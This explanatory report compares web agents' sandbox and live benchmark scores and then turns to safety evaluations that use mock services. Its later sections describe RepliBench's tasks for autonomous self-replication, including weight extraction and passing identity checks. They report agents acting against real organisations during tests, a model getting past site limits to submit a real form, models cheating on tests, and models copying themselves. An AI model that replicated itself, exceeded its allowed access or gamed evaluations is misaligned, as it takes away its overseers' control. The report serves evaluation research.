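People graded both sets of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs, but its gap of −1.2 points still can't be interpreted because the sandbox sample of about 78 tasks gives a margin of error of roughly 12 points. SynthAgent's gaps can't be interpreted either until people grade the live runs, because changing the judge from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1 halves the trained model's live score.

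## How well does a sandbox score predict live success?

If one agent does far better than another in a sandbox, it will probably do better on live sites too. Its success rate on live sites is much harder to predict. Even the evidence that rankings carry over is limited, because it comes from small groups of agents that were given different tasks in the sandbox than on live sites.

### Predicting the order and predicting the rate

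Suppose three agents complete 80%, 60% and 40% of tasks in a sandbox, and 40%, 30% and 20% on live sites. The sandbox scores rank the agents correctly, which is all a developer needs to pick the best one. But a customer who expects that agent to complete 80% of tasks on live sites will find that it completes only 40%.

Robotics researchers have the same problem with simulated robots. The team behind *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn from human demonstrations, compares simulated and real success in three ways. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the pairs of success rates follow a straight line. Spearman's rank correlation looks only at positions. If *d* is the difference between an agent's two ranks and *N* is the number of agents, then, without ties:

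ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*N*(*N*² − 1))

A value of 1 means the order is the same in both settings, and −1 means it is reversed. The third measure is mean maximum rank violation. For each agent, it takes the largest real-world difference in success between that agent and any other that the simulation ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences across agents. Swapping two agents that are 30 points apart therefore raises the result much more than swapping two that are one point apart.

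None of these measures detects a uniform loss. In the example above, both correlations are 1 and the rank violation is zero, although every live score is half the sandbox score. An evaluator who wants to predict live success rates also has to report the average gap.

Pooling results across tasks can inflate a correlation. H2RBench has only four methods per task, so it calculates correlations over all 16 method-task combinations. If some tasks are easy in both settings and others are hard in both, the pooled correlation will be high even when the simulation ranks the methods badly within each task. Pooling results from easy and hard websites would have the same effect.

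### WebForge's argument that its results transfer

In an appendix to the WebForge paper, Yuan and colleagues assess transfer to the live web mainly by comparing rankings, and they consider a formal correlation study beyond the scope of their work. WebForge ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. A live benchmark from Browser Use, the company behind the open-source agent of the same name, ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 second and GPT-5 third.

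This is very little evidence. Three models can finish in six orders, so two unrelated tests would agree one time in six. Yuan and colleagues did not test GPT-5 itself, though they did test GPT-5.2 and two smaller versions of GPT-5. That leaves two models in common, which unrelated tests would rank in the same order half the time.

*Browser Agent Benchmark* (Yue, 2026) describes the live test, which has 100 hard tasks, 20 from each of five sources. A language model judges the runs, and its verdicts matched human labels on 87% of 200 runs. The leaderboard now lists newer Gemini and Claude models, and GPT-5-mini is the only model on it that also has a WebForge score.

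GPT-5-mini's results don't fit the claim of a stable order very well. On WebForge it scored 60.4%, level with the larger GPT-5.2 at 59.5%. On Yue's live tasks it scored 37.0%, far below GPT-5 at 52.4%. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 are different models, so these scores don't prove a reversal, but it would be surprising if GPT-5.2 were no better than GPT-5-mini on the live tasks. The WebForge set-up may have lowered GPT-5.2's score. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5.2 wrote about 1,000 tokens per task, compared with 9,700 for GPT-5-mini, so it may have done much less reasoning.

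Yuan and colleagues also note that removing screenshots lowered scores by about 16 points, similar to the effect in VisualWebArena, an image-based relative of WebArena. This suggests that WebForge's tasks require vision. But because VisualWebArena is also a sandbox, the similarity doesn't suggest that WebForge scores predict live ones.

The WebForge paper acknowledges what its sites lack. Its shops have tens or hundreds of products instead of millions. The sites have no server behind them and can't reproduce prices that change by the second, several people editing the same document, or a transaction that the server has to undo. If agents differ in how well they handle these conditions, their ranking on live sites could differ from their ranking in the sandbox.

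### Rank agreement in other results

*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) reports scores in both settings for a larger set of agents. The team tested two small open-weight models, each untrained and after training separately on Synatra, ADP and the team's own recreated sites. Synatra and ADP are existing collections of training data. The sandbox was the 165-task WebArena-Lite, and the live test used the 220 Online-Mind2Web tasks that remained after excluding those whose sites blocked agents.

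| Model and training | WebArena-Lite (sandbox) | Online-Mind2Web (live) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 7.9% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, Synatra | 3.6% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, ADP | 6.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, recreated sites | 13.9% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 3.0% | 11.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Synatra | 6.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ADP | 9.1% | 24.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, recreated sites | 12.7% | 24.5% |

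The rank correlation between sandbox and live scores is about 0.74, with tied agents given their average rank. The top three agents are the same in both settings, though in a different order. All eight agents scored 5 to 15 points higher live, so the sandbox predicted their order much better than their success rates.

With only eight agents, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.95. Several of the sandbox scores are only a few tasks apart (3.0% is five tasks and 3.6% is six), so part of the order is due to chance. The agents are variations on two weak models, so the result may not hold for strong models from different companies.

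Sandbox rankings match live rankings in only some of the other groups of agents. The two Fara models and the GPT-5.4 agent rank in the same order on the six sandboxed sites as on WebVoyager, although Fara-7B scored 18.8% in the sandbox and 73.5% live. Kim and colleagues compared four agents that read pages in different ways. The agent that searches saved text came last in the sandbox but second on live questions, and the rank correlation for the four is only 0.4. The live questions required much less form-filling than the sandbox tasks.

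The newest leaderboards have the same top model, GPT-6.1 Sol. It shares first place on the sandboxed WebArena-Pro, and on 29 October 2026 it was first on Browser Use's *Best model for browser agents* (2026), a leaderboard of 180 live tasks, with 81.3 out of 100. One very strong model leading both is little evidence that they rank the other models in the same order. The live score is an average of partial marks, not a success rate, so subtracting one score from the other wouldn't measure the performance gap.

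Research on face recognition suggests that even if one sandbox predicts live success well, another may not. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) ranked 24 models on several sets of synthetic faces and compared the rankings with those from seven sets of real ones. The two best synthetic sets had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the real sets, but another had −0.52, so it tended to rank the better models lower. Web replicas could vary just as much, so their builders would have to measure each replica's rank agreement with live sites.

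### Training on replicas of live sites

Replicas can preserve enough of a site to teach an agent how to use the original. Awadallah and colleagues built working copies of four WebVoyager sites, had their GPT-5.4 agent complete tasks on the copies, and trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate the successful runs. They then tested the model on the live sites.

| Live site | Control | With replica training | Gain in points |
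|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 87.5% | 92.5% | 5.0 |
| Apple | 68.8% | 81.3% | 12.5 |
| Hugging Face | 59.5% | 73.0% | 13.5 |
| GitHub | 75.6% | 85.4% | 9.8 |
| Combined | 73.4% | 83.4% | 10.0 |

The control was the same base model, trained on a small amount of data from unrelated sites so that it could operate in the harness. This rules out a difference in the base model and the possibility that the gain came only from learning the harness's commands.

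The second model's gain could be due to extra training. It received the control's data plus the replica runs, so it saw more examples of GPT-5.4 completing tasks. The same number of extra examples from unrelated sites might also have raised its score. A third model trained on the control's data plus those unrelated examples would show how much of the gain depends on copying these particular sites.

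The percentages are consistent with 150 live tasks, of which the control completed 110 and the replica-trained model 125. If the two results were independent, the 10-point gain would have a margin of error of about 9 points. The true margin is probably smaller because both models attempted the same tasks. It's also reassuring that scores improved on all four sites.

VeriEnv, built by Chae and colleagues, tests a different kind of transfer, from copied sites to unfamiliar live ones. A coding agent receives screenshots of a real site and writes a working copy with its own database, at an average cost of $3.60. A language model then writes tasks, along with programs that check the database for the right result. The team trained on 97 of these copies and excluded any that overlapped with the test sites. The live results therefore measure general browsing skill, not how closely a copy resembles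 its original.

Training on the recreated sites raised Qwen3-4B's live success rate by 7.3 points and Llama's by 13.2. The margin of error is about 7 points for each, so Qwen's gain is only just distinguishable from chance. Qwen's score rose from 9.4% to 23.5% on medium tasks but fell from 11.6% to 7.0% on hard ones.

The controls are weaker than in the Fara experiment, because the baseline models had no web training. The other two training sets helped Qwen little or not at all, which suggests that it learned something useful from the recreated sites. ADP raised Llama's live score almost as much as the recreated sites did, which Chae and colleagues attribute to overlap between ADP's data and the benchmark.

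They also claim that the difference between synthetic and real environments is much smaller for websites than for robots, if the copy reproduces the site's functions faithfully. To test whether an agent could master one site by practising on a copy, they cloned WebArena's sites and used the originals as stand-ins for real services. The agents improved, but because the originals were also sandboxed, the experiment can't show what would happen on a site that changes or blocks visitors.

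*WebHarbor* (2026) presents a collection of 153 replica sites and uses it to train another small Qwen model by trial and error. The paper describes the model as competitive with leading open-source agents on live benchmarks. The training set excluded all 15 WebVoyager sites. Like VeriEnv's live results, this is evidence that practice on copies builds skills that carry over to other sites.

### Why successful training doesn't show that scores match

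An agent can learn useful skills in a sandbox even if its score there overstates how often it will succeed on the live web. For example, it can learn where to find GitHub's search filters from a copy of the site that lacks the slow pages and long lists of results that cause failures on the real one.

The Fara experiment compares two models on live sites. To find out whether replica scores match live ones, Awadallah and colleagues would also need to test each model on tasks from the four replicas. An agent could score 70% or 95% on the replicas and still show the same 10-point live gain.

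Gains from training can also differ between settings. When Wang and colleagues trained a small model on WebArena's sites, it improved about three times as much on those sites as on live ones.

A replica may also be good enough for training but not for measurement. Four graduate students reviewed a sample of VeriEnv's sites and tasks and found that the automatic check judged completion correctly for 76% of the tasks. Most of the errors came from database resets that changed the site's data, and rerunning the checking programs can detect them. Training can still work with some wrong labels, but a published success rate with that many wrong verdicts would be hard to trust.

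### A simple model of losses at each step

A short calculation shows why the same live web can cost one agent a little and another a lot. Let *S* be the agent's success rate in the sandbox and *n* the number of steps in a task. At each step there is a chance *f* of a disturbance that the sandbox lacks, such as a pop-up or a page that fails to load, and the agent recovers from it with probability *r*. Each step then ruins the run with probability *f*(1 − *r*), and the agent gets through all *n* steps only if none of them does:

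live success = *S* × (1 − *f*(1 − *r*))^*n*

Two agents with the same sandbox score can have different live success rates if one recovers from disturbances more often. In a hypothetical example, both agents succeed on 60% of 20-step tasks in the sandbox, and each live step has a 5% chance of a disturbance. If the first agent recovers 80% of the time, each step has a 1% chance of ruining the run, and live success is 0.60 × 0.99^20, or about 49%. If the second recovers only half the time, that chance is 2.5%, and live success is 0.60 × 0.975^20, or about 36%.

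The length of the task matters as much as recovery does:

| Steps | Live success, *r* = 80% | Live success, *r* = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 53% |
| 20 | 49% | 36% |
| 60 | 33% | 13% |

Evaluators can't work out both the disturbance rate and the recovery rate from a single live score. A 2% chance of a disturbance with 50% recovery gives the same 49% score as a 5% chance with 80% recovery. To tell these cases apart, evaluators would have to count the disturbances in the logs.

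The formula assumes that disturbances are independent and equally likely at every step. They probably cluster instead, which would make the formula overstate the loss. Consent banners usually appear on the first page, and a site that blocks an agent once will often keep blocking it. If disturbances occur on only a tenth of sites, but at half of all steps there, the average is still 5% per step. With 80% recovery, the agent loses most of its successes on those sites but none elsewhere, so its overall live success is about 55%, compared with 49% under the formula.

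Mixing short and long tasks has a similar effect. Awadallah and colleagues found that success fell as runs got longer for all three sizes of their model. An agent's sandbox successes therefore tend to come from its shorter runs, which are less exposed to disturbances. If half the tasks take 5 steps with 90% success and half take 35 steps with 30% success, the averages are still 20 steps and 60%, but live success is 53% if the agent recovers from 80% of disturbances.

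Other kinds of dependence increase the loss. An agent that can't close one banner will probably fail to close the next. Recovering from a disturbance also uses steps, which exposes the agent to more disturbances and brings it closer to the step limit.

Recovery also depends on the type of fault, which a single value of *r* does not show. The failed clicks that Bai and colleagues injected reduced agents' performance so little that the formula would imply recovery above 99%. WAREX's agent on WebVoyager, however, almost never recovered from a network error until its prompt included an instruction to refresh.

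The formula cannot give a live score above the sandbox score, although many published live scores are higher. It applies only when the tasks are the same in both settings, and it leaves out grading errors and outdated answers.

### Why one fixed discount fails

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost roughly a third of their sandbox scores in *WebChoreArena*'s live test, but taking a third off underestimates the live scores of two other agents. The GPT-5.4 agent scored 79.4% on the six Fara sites, which predicts 53% on live sites. It scored 83.4% on Online-Mind2Web and 57.4% on WebTailBench. For Fara-7B, the same calculation predicts about 13%, and the agent scored 34.1% on Online-Mind2Web.

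One reason is that agents differ in abilities a sandbox may never test. Yue reports that Browser Use's hosted agent, which includes CAPTCHA solving and measures to avoid detection, scored 78%, while Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the other companies' models running on Browser Use's open-source software at launch, scored 62.0%. The underlying models also differ, so the browser service may account for only part of the 16-point gap, but a sandbox without CAPTCHAs would not measure that part.

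The same agent, scored the same way, can get very different results on different sets of tasks. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) reports results for one trained agent on 100 synthetic tasks and 50 human-verified ones. The agent got 43% of the synthetic tasks fully right but only 14% of the human-verified ones, a relative drop of 67%. On a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers, its score fell from 0.466 to 0.428, a relative drop of 8%. How much to discount a sandbox score therefore depends on where the tasks came from and whether partial answers count.

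The date of a live test matters because sites change how they treat automated visitors. Chae and colleagues dropped 80 of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks, or 27%, because of blocking. In the experiments for *WebHarbor*, published eight months later, bot detection blocked about 38%. Online-Mind2Web's creators left out heavily protected sites in 2025, so blocking may have become more common since then. The two teams' browsers and networks may also explain the difference. If blocked tasks count as failures, an agent that completes 60% of the tasks it can reach would score 44% with 27% of tasks blocked and 37% with 38% blocked.

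### A study that would measure the gap

The most informative experiment would run the same agents on the same tasks, on both live sites and faithful copies. WebHarbor has made this easier because its 153 replicas include all 15 WebVoyager sites. Its builders started from WebVoyager's 643 tasks and found that about 22% were outdated on the live sites, which leaves around 500 that might work on both.

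Each task should go through the same procedure:

1. A person completes it on the live site and on the copy during the week of the test and records the correct answer for each. Tasks that a person can't complete in both places drop out.
2. Each agent attempts it several times in each setting, alternating between the two so that an unannounced model update affects both equally. The harness and step limit stay the same.
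3. People grade every run from the same kind of evidence, with the web address hidden so that they don't know which setting it came from. For the copies, a database check provides a second verdict and shows how often this kind of grading is wrong.
4. For every failure, someone records the first thing that went wrong, such as a block, a login request, a pop-up, a page that differs from the copy, or an ordinary mistake by the agent.

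The overall gap is the average of the gaps for the individual tasks. The repeated runs on the copy also show how much an agent's results vary when the site doesn't change, so evaluators don't mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the live web.

Adding sites would improve the estimate more than adding tasks on the same sites. If the true gap varied between sites with a standard deviation of 15 points (a guess), 15 sites would give a margin of error of at least 8 points, however many tasks each one had. With 60 sites, the margin could fall to about 4 points. Measuring rank agreement also takes a fair number of agents. Even with 20 agents, an observed correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 0.9.

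The copies would need checking first. When the WebHarbor team reviewed 26 pilot sites, they found visual defects in 13 and broken or shallow functions in 14, such as buttons that did nothing. People then reviewed each finished site two or three times. But the builders chose which pages and functions to include by looking at the tasks, so a wrong turn on a copy may lead nowhere, while on the real site it leads to thousands of irrelevant pages. That could make the copy easier for a reason unrelated to pop-ups or blocking. Adding tasks the builders never saw would help reveal this.

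Using the same tasks in a sandbox and on the live web isn't enough by itself to show why scores differ. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) tested four versions of an agent in a simulated web and in a real browser, with the same 150 tasks, starting pages, prompt and step budget. The two set-ups still differed in how the agent saw pages, how the software interpreted its actions, and how the runs were graded. The paper acknowledges that its results can't separate the effects of these differences.

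WebVoyager's tasks would also limit what the study could measure, since they don't require an account. About a third of WebHarbor's 3,518 tasks require one, and a similar share change something on the site. Running those tasks on the original live sites would need test accounts and the sites' permission.

### Are live and controlled tests substitutes?

Some researchers prefer live testing because it resembles how customers will use agents. *WebCoach* (2025) tests its memory system for web agents only on WebVoyager, and argues that live pages narrow the gap between simulation and reality and expose agents to changing content, login barriers and altered layouts.

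Live pages don't guarantee a realistic test, however, because the set of tasks can still be narrow. WebVoyager has no tasks that require a login, so an agent's score there is little evidence of how well it handles logins.

Other researchers prefer controlled sites for measuring progress. Kerboua and colleagues argue that live benchmarks cover more sites but sacrifice reproducibility, because pages and data change between runs. On this view, a live score might rise because changes to the sites made the tasks easier, not because the agent improved.

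Zhu and colleagues compare the controlled test to a wind tunnel and treat controlled and live tests as complements. A controlled comparison of models and a live comparison of complete products can both be right and still have different winners.

That position fits the evidence best. A developer comparing two versions of an agent can learn a lot from a sandbox, especially if the difference is large, and can add disturbances one at a time to find out why a version fails. But a company deciding whether to let an agent place customers' orders needs a live success rate, and no published method converts a sandbox score into one reliably enough.

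Zhu and colleagues also suggest a test for whether scores from old and new versions of a benchmark can be reported as linked results. The same test would work for a site and its replica. Evaluators run the same agents on both and check how much each score shifts and whether the ranking changes. The results can be linked if all the scores shift by about the same amount and the ranking stays the same. The scores of Chae and colleagues' eight agents shifted by 5 to 15 points and their ranking changed, so their sandbox and live scores would have to be reported separately.

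## What does the gap mean for safety tests that use mock services?

An agent that succeeds against a mock bank or cloud provider may fail against a real one, and an agent that fails the mock test may only have lacked the time or tools to succeed. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often can't run a live trial to find out. An average success rate is also less useful to them because a dangerous action may only have to work once, so a success rate of one in 20, which would make a shopping agent useless, could still be dangerous.

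### Why evaluators avoid real services

Some tests would be illegal, or close to illegal, on a real service. For example, an evaluator who let an agent send a fake identity document to a real bank might be committing fraud. Real services also change their pages and keep data about earlier visitors, so the second model tested wouldn't face the same conditions as the first.

Live tests can also affect people who never agreed to take part. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute gave agents open internet access during a cyber-security test, because a human attacker would have it. According to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm, but GitHub confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service.

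A mock service doesn't remove this risk if the agent can still reach the real one. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that an unreleased model submitted a real government form because the practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it by accident.

Evaluators have since cut back on live access. The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then announced on 1 October in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most evaluations could resume with tighter controls on internet use. Anthropic has restricted live access across its internal evaluations and dropped some public ones or moved them offline, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. OpenAI has built an "offline world"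 of saved web material and considers the live internet unnecessary for "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. More safety results will therefore come from sandboxes, with fewer live results to check them against.

### What RepliBench tests

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tests the skills an AI agent would need to replicate autonomously, meaning to create copies of itself that can spread across the internet. The institute divided this process into parts small enough to test. The resulting 20 families of tasks cover four capabilities: obtaining the model's weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running. The institute's summary gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place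 and 86 in another.

The summary describes five of the families:

| Task family | What the agent has to do | What it works with |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud sign-up | Open an Amazon Web Services account | Simulated email and text-message verification |
| Identity check | Pass a "Know Your Customer" check, of the kind banks use to confirm who a customer is | A simple checking system |
| Weight extraction | Copy model weights to another server | Security measures of varying strength |
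| Recursive replication | Install a copy that can repeat the task itself | A network of machines |
| Command and control | Build software that coordinates many machines | A network of machines and a fixed specification |

All the tasks ran in a sandbox, with simulated payment processors, cloud providers and other outside services "where possible". Some services may therefore have been real, but the summary doesn't list them task by task. It isn't clear, for instance, whether the task of sending a bitcoin transaction used the real network.

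Some stand-ins are probably also more realistic than others. A server on a test network works much like a rented one, so installing software on it is close to the real task. But a simple identity check may have little in common with a bank's, which can involve several databases and a human reviewer.

The seven models the institute tested did well on tasks with clear interfaces, such as choosing a suitable server on a cloud provider's website, but failed the identity check completely. The best model had a pass@10 score above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine when only the hardest variants counted.

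Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so it can be much higher than the success rate of a single attempt. If the attempts are independent, a task with a 6.7% success rate has a pass@10 of 50%.

The institute concludes from these results only that a model probably can't replicate autonomously if it can't perform all the component tasks. A model that performs them all may still fail at the whole process. The institute would like to test that process from start to finish in a realistic security environment, but considers this difficult because real systems are complex.

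### Higher scores in simplified tests

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%. These are average success rates over ten attempts at each task, so they aren't comparable with the pass@10 scores.

The institute still thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The tasks are simplified, and a real agent would have to complete several of them in sequence without being detected. The models were also worse at the later stages of installing copies and keeping them running than at obtaining money and computing power. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect RepliBench score wouldn't necessarily mean a model could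 replicate.

An agent's chance of completing a whole process can be much lower than its chance of passing each stage. If an agent had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time (0.6⁴). One retry at each stage would raise this to 50%, because the chance of passing each stage would rise to 84% (1 − 0.4²). But retries elsewhere wouldn't help if every route required an identity check that the agent couldn't pass.

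The institute's judgement covers models released up to October 2025, so it's out of date for today's best models. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.2 and stronger models had replicated themselves from start to finish, though only in simplified tests with some security steps removed. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that smaller models could carry out the individual steps but struggled to complete the sequence.

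In Anthropic's tests, the models copied themselves to ordinary internet-connected devices instead of machines in a data centre. An agent that did this might never need a cloud account or a bank's approval, so failing RepliBench's identity check is weaker evidence of safety than it seemed in 2025, even if the mock check was perfectly realistic.

### How mock services can mislead in both directions

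A mock service overstates an agent's ability when it leaves out obstacles that the real service has. A mock cloud provider may never block a visitor for being a bot, and its pages may always load. When RepliBench simulates the text message that confirms a new account, the agent presumably doesn't need a working phone number. A real provider can also review the account later and close it, but the test may end as soon as the account is created.

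Agents can also take shortcuts that the evaluators didn't intend. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five leading models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs in the institute's cyber tests. Some of those attempts presumably failed, so scores weren't necessarily inflated by that much. But an evaluator who counts a successful shortcut as a pass will credit the model with a skill it didn't use.

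Tests can understate ability by limiting the agent's time, attempts, tools or choice of route. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do, because it doesn't use the maximum computing power and doesn't always build a special harness for each model. When its researchers spent two weeks improving one model's harness for cyber tasks, the success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and someone with months to prepare might raise it further.

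The identity check is another example. The AI Security Institute expected scores on it to improve substantially because better image-generation models had come out after the tests. The tested models' complete failure was therefore partly due to the tools available at the time, and a test from early 2025 can't rule out success now.

Some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue. Others skipped parts of a task that seemed unethical, or stopped early. The grader records a failure in each case, even if the model could have done the task. It is also unclear whether models with low scores on ClawBench, the live test of orders and bookings, were unable to do the tasks, since GPT-5.4 ended more than half of its runs itself.

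For some stand-ins, it is unclear even whether the test overstates or understates a model's ability. In RepliBench, models had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. Real people might be more suspicious, or they might be easier to persuade than a simulated person who has been told to be careful, and finding out would mean trying to deceive real people.

A mock test is still informative if its differences from the live service all make the task easier or all make it harder. If a mock identity check is easier than any real one, and the agent has plenty of time and the best available tools, failure is strong evidence that the agent would also fail on live services. Success against a mock that is harder than the real service would be equally strong evidence of danger. RepliBench leaves out some real obstacles but also limits the agent, so interpreting a pass or a failure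 requires looking at the particular task.

### Why one success can matter more than the average

If an agent has a 5% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. A safety evaluator therefore can't dismiss a 5% success rate if the agent can keep trying and a single success would do serious harm.

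The calculation is right only if one failed attempt doesn't affect the next. This is often a reasonable assumption in a sandbox, because the evaluator resets the mock service each time. But a real provider keeps its records. If it bans the agent after the first failed attempt, the agent can't make the other 19 attempts, and its chance of success stays at 5%.

Attempts can also be linked without a ban. Suppose one provider in ten has checks that the agent can pass at all, and the agent succeeds there half the time. Its average success rate is 5%. With *n* providers and *m* attempts at each, the chance of at least one success is:

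1 − (1 − 0.1 × (1 − 0.5^*m*))^*n*

| 20 attempts divided among | Average success rate | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 providers, one attempt each | 5% | 64% |
| 4 providers, five attempts each | 5% | 33% |
| 1 provider, 20 attempts | 5% | 10% |

At a single provider, the agent has a 90% chance of facing checks it can't pass no matter how often it tries. Even trying 20 separate companies may not give it 20 independent chances, because several might buy their identity checks or bot protection from the same supplier.

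A pass@10 score from a sandbox doesn't carry over directly to live services. It assumes ten fresh starts, which a real provider may not allow, and this can make the score too high. The sandbox may also contain only one provider, which can make the score too low because the real world has many.

Rare successes are also hard to rule out by testing. If an agent fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 5% or more takes 59 failures in a row, and ruling out 1% or more takes 299. These numbers assume independent attempts on the same mock service, so they don't account for any difference between the mock and the real service.

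### What consumer web benchmarks can add

Tests of shopping and booking agents measure some of the conditions that mock services leave out. They give rough rates of blocking and show how much pop-ups and server errors can lower success. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities could add these conditions to a mock provider without involving a real company. The mock provider might sometimes time out, block some visitors, and keep a record of failed sign-ups between runs.

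Nobody knows how strict a mock bank or cloud provider should be, so evaluators would have to report results at several levels. RepliBench already does this for the security around model weights. If an agent failed even at the most lenient level, the exact settings would matter much less.

The drops in consumer benchmarks are not reassuring for safety, though. WebChoreArena's two stronger models scored about a third lower on live sites than in the sandbox. The same relative drop would reduce a 60% success rate to about 40%. Even a 92% relative drop, to 5%, would leave a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts.

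Consumer benchmarks are a poor guide to the hardest steps in RepliBench. ClawBench excludes tasks with identity checks or mandatory phone codes, so its scores don't measure how often agents would pass those checks. Its tasks are also ordinary requests, such as ordering skincare products. A cloud provider may examine a new account that asks for expensive computing power much more closely than a shop examines an order.

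Live benchmarks would be more useful to safety evaluators if their developers published the result of every attempt, labelled by site and date, rather than a single average. Evaluators could then use repeated attempts on the same site to see how often a blocked agent stays blocked, which they need to know to choose between the rows of the table above.

Testing the last stage of replication, in which a copy has to keep running for an extended period, would require longer runs. ClawBench ends each run after at most 30 minutes, which is too soon to see whether a provider would later close the account.
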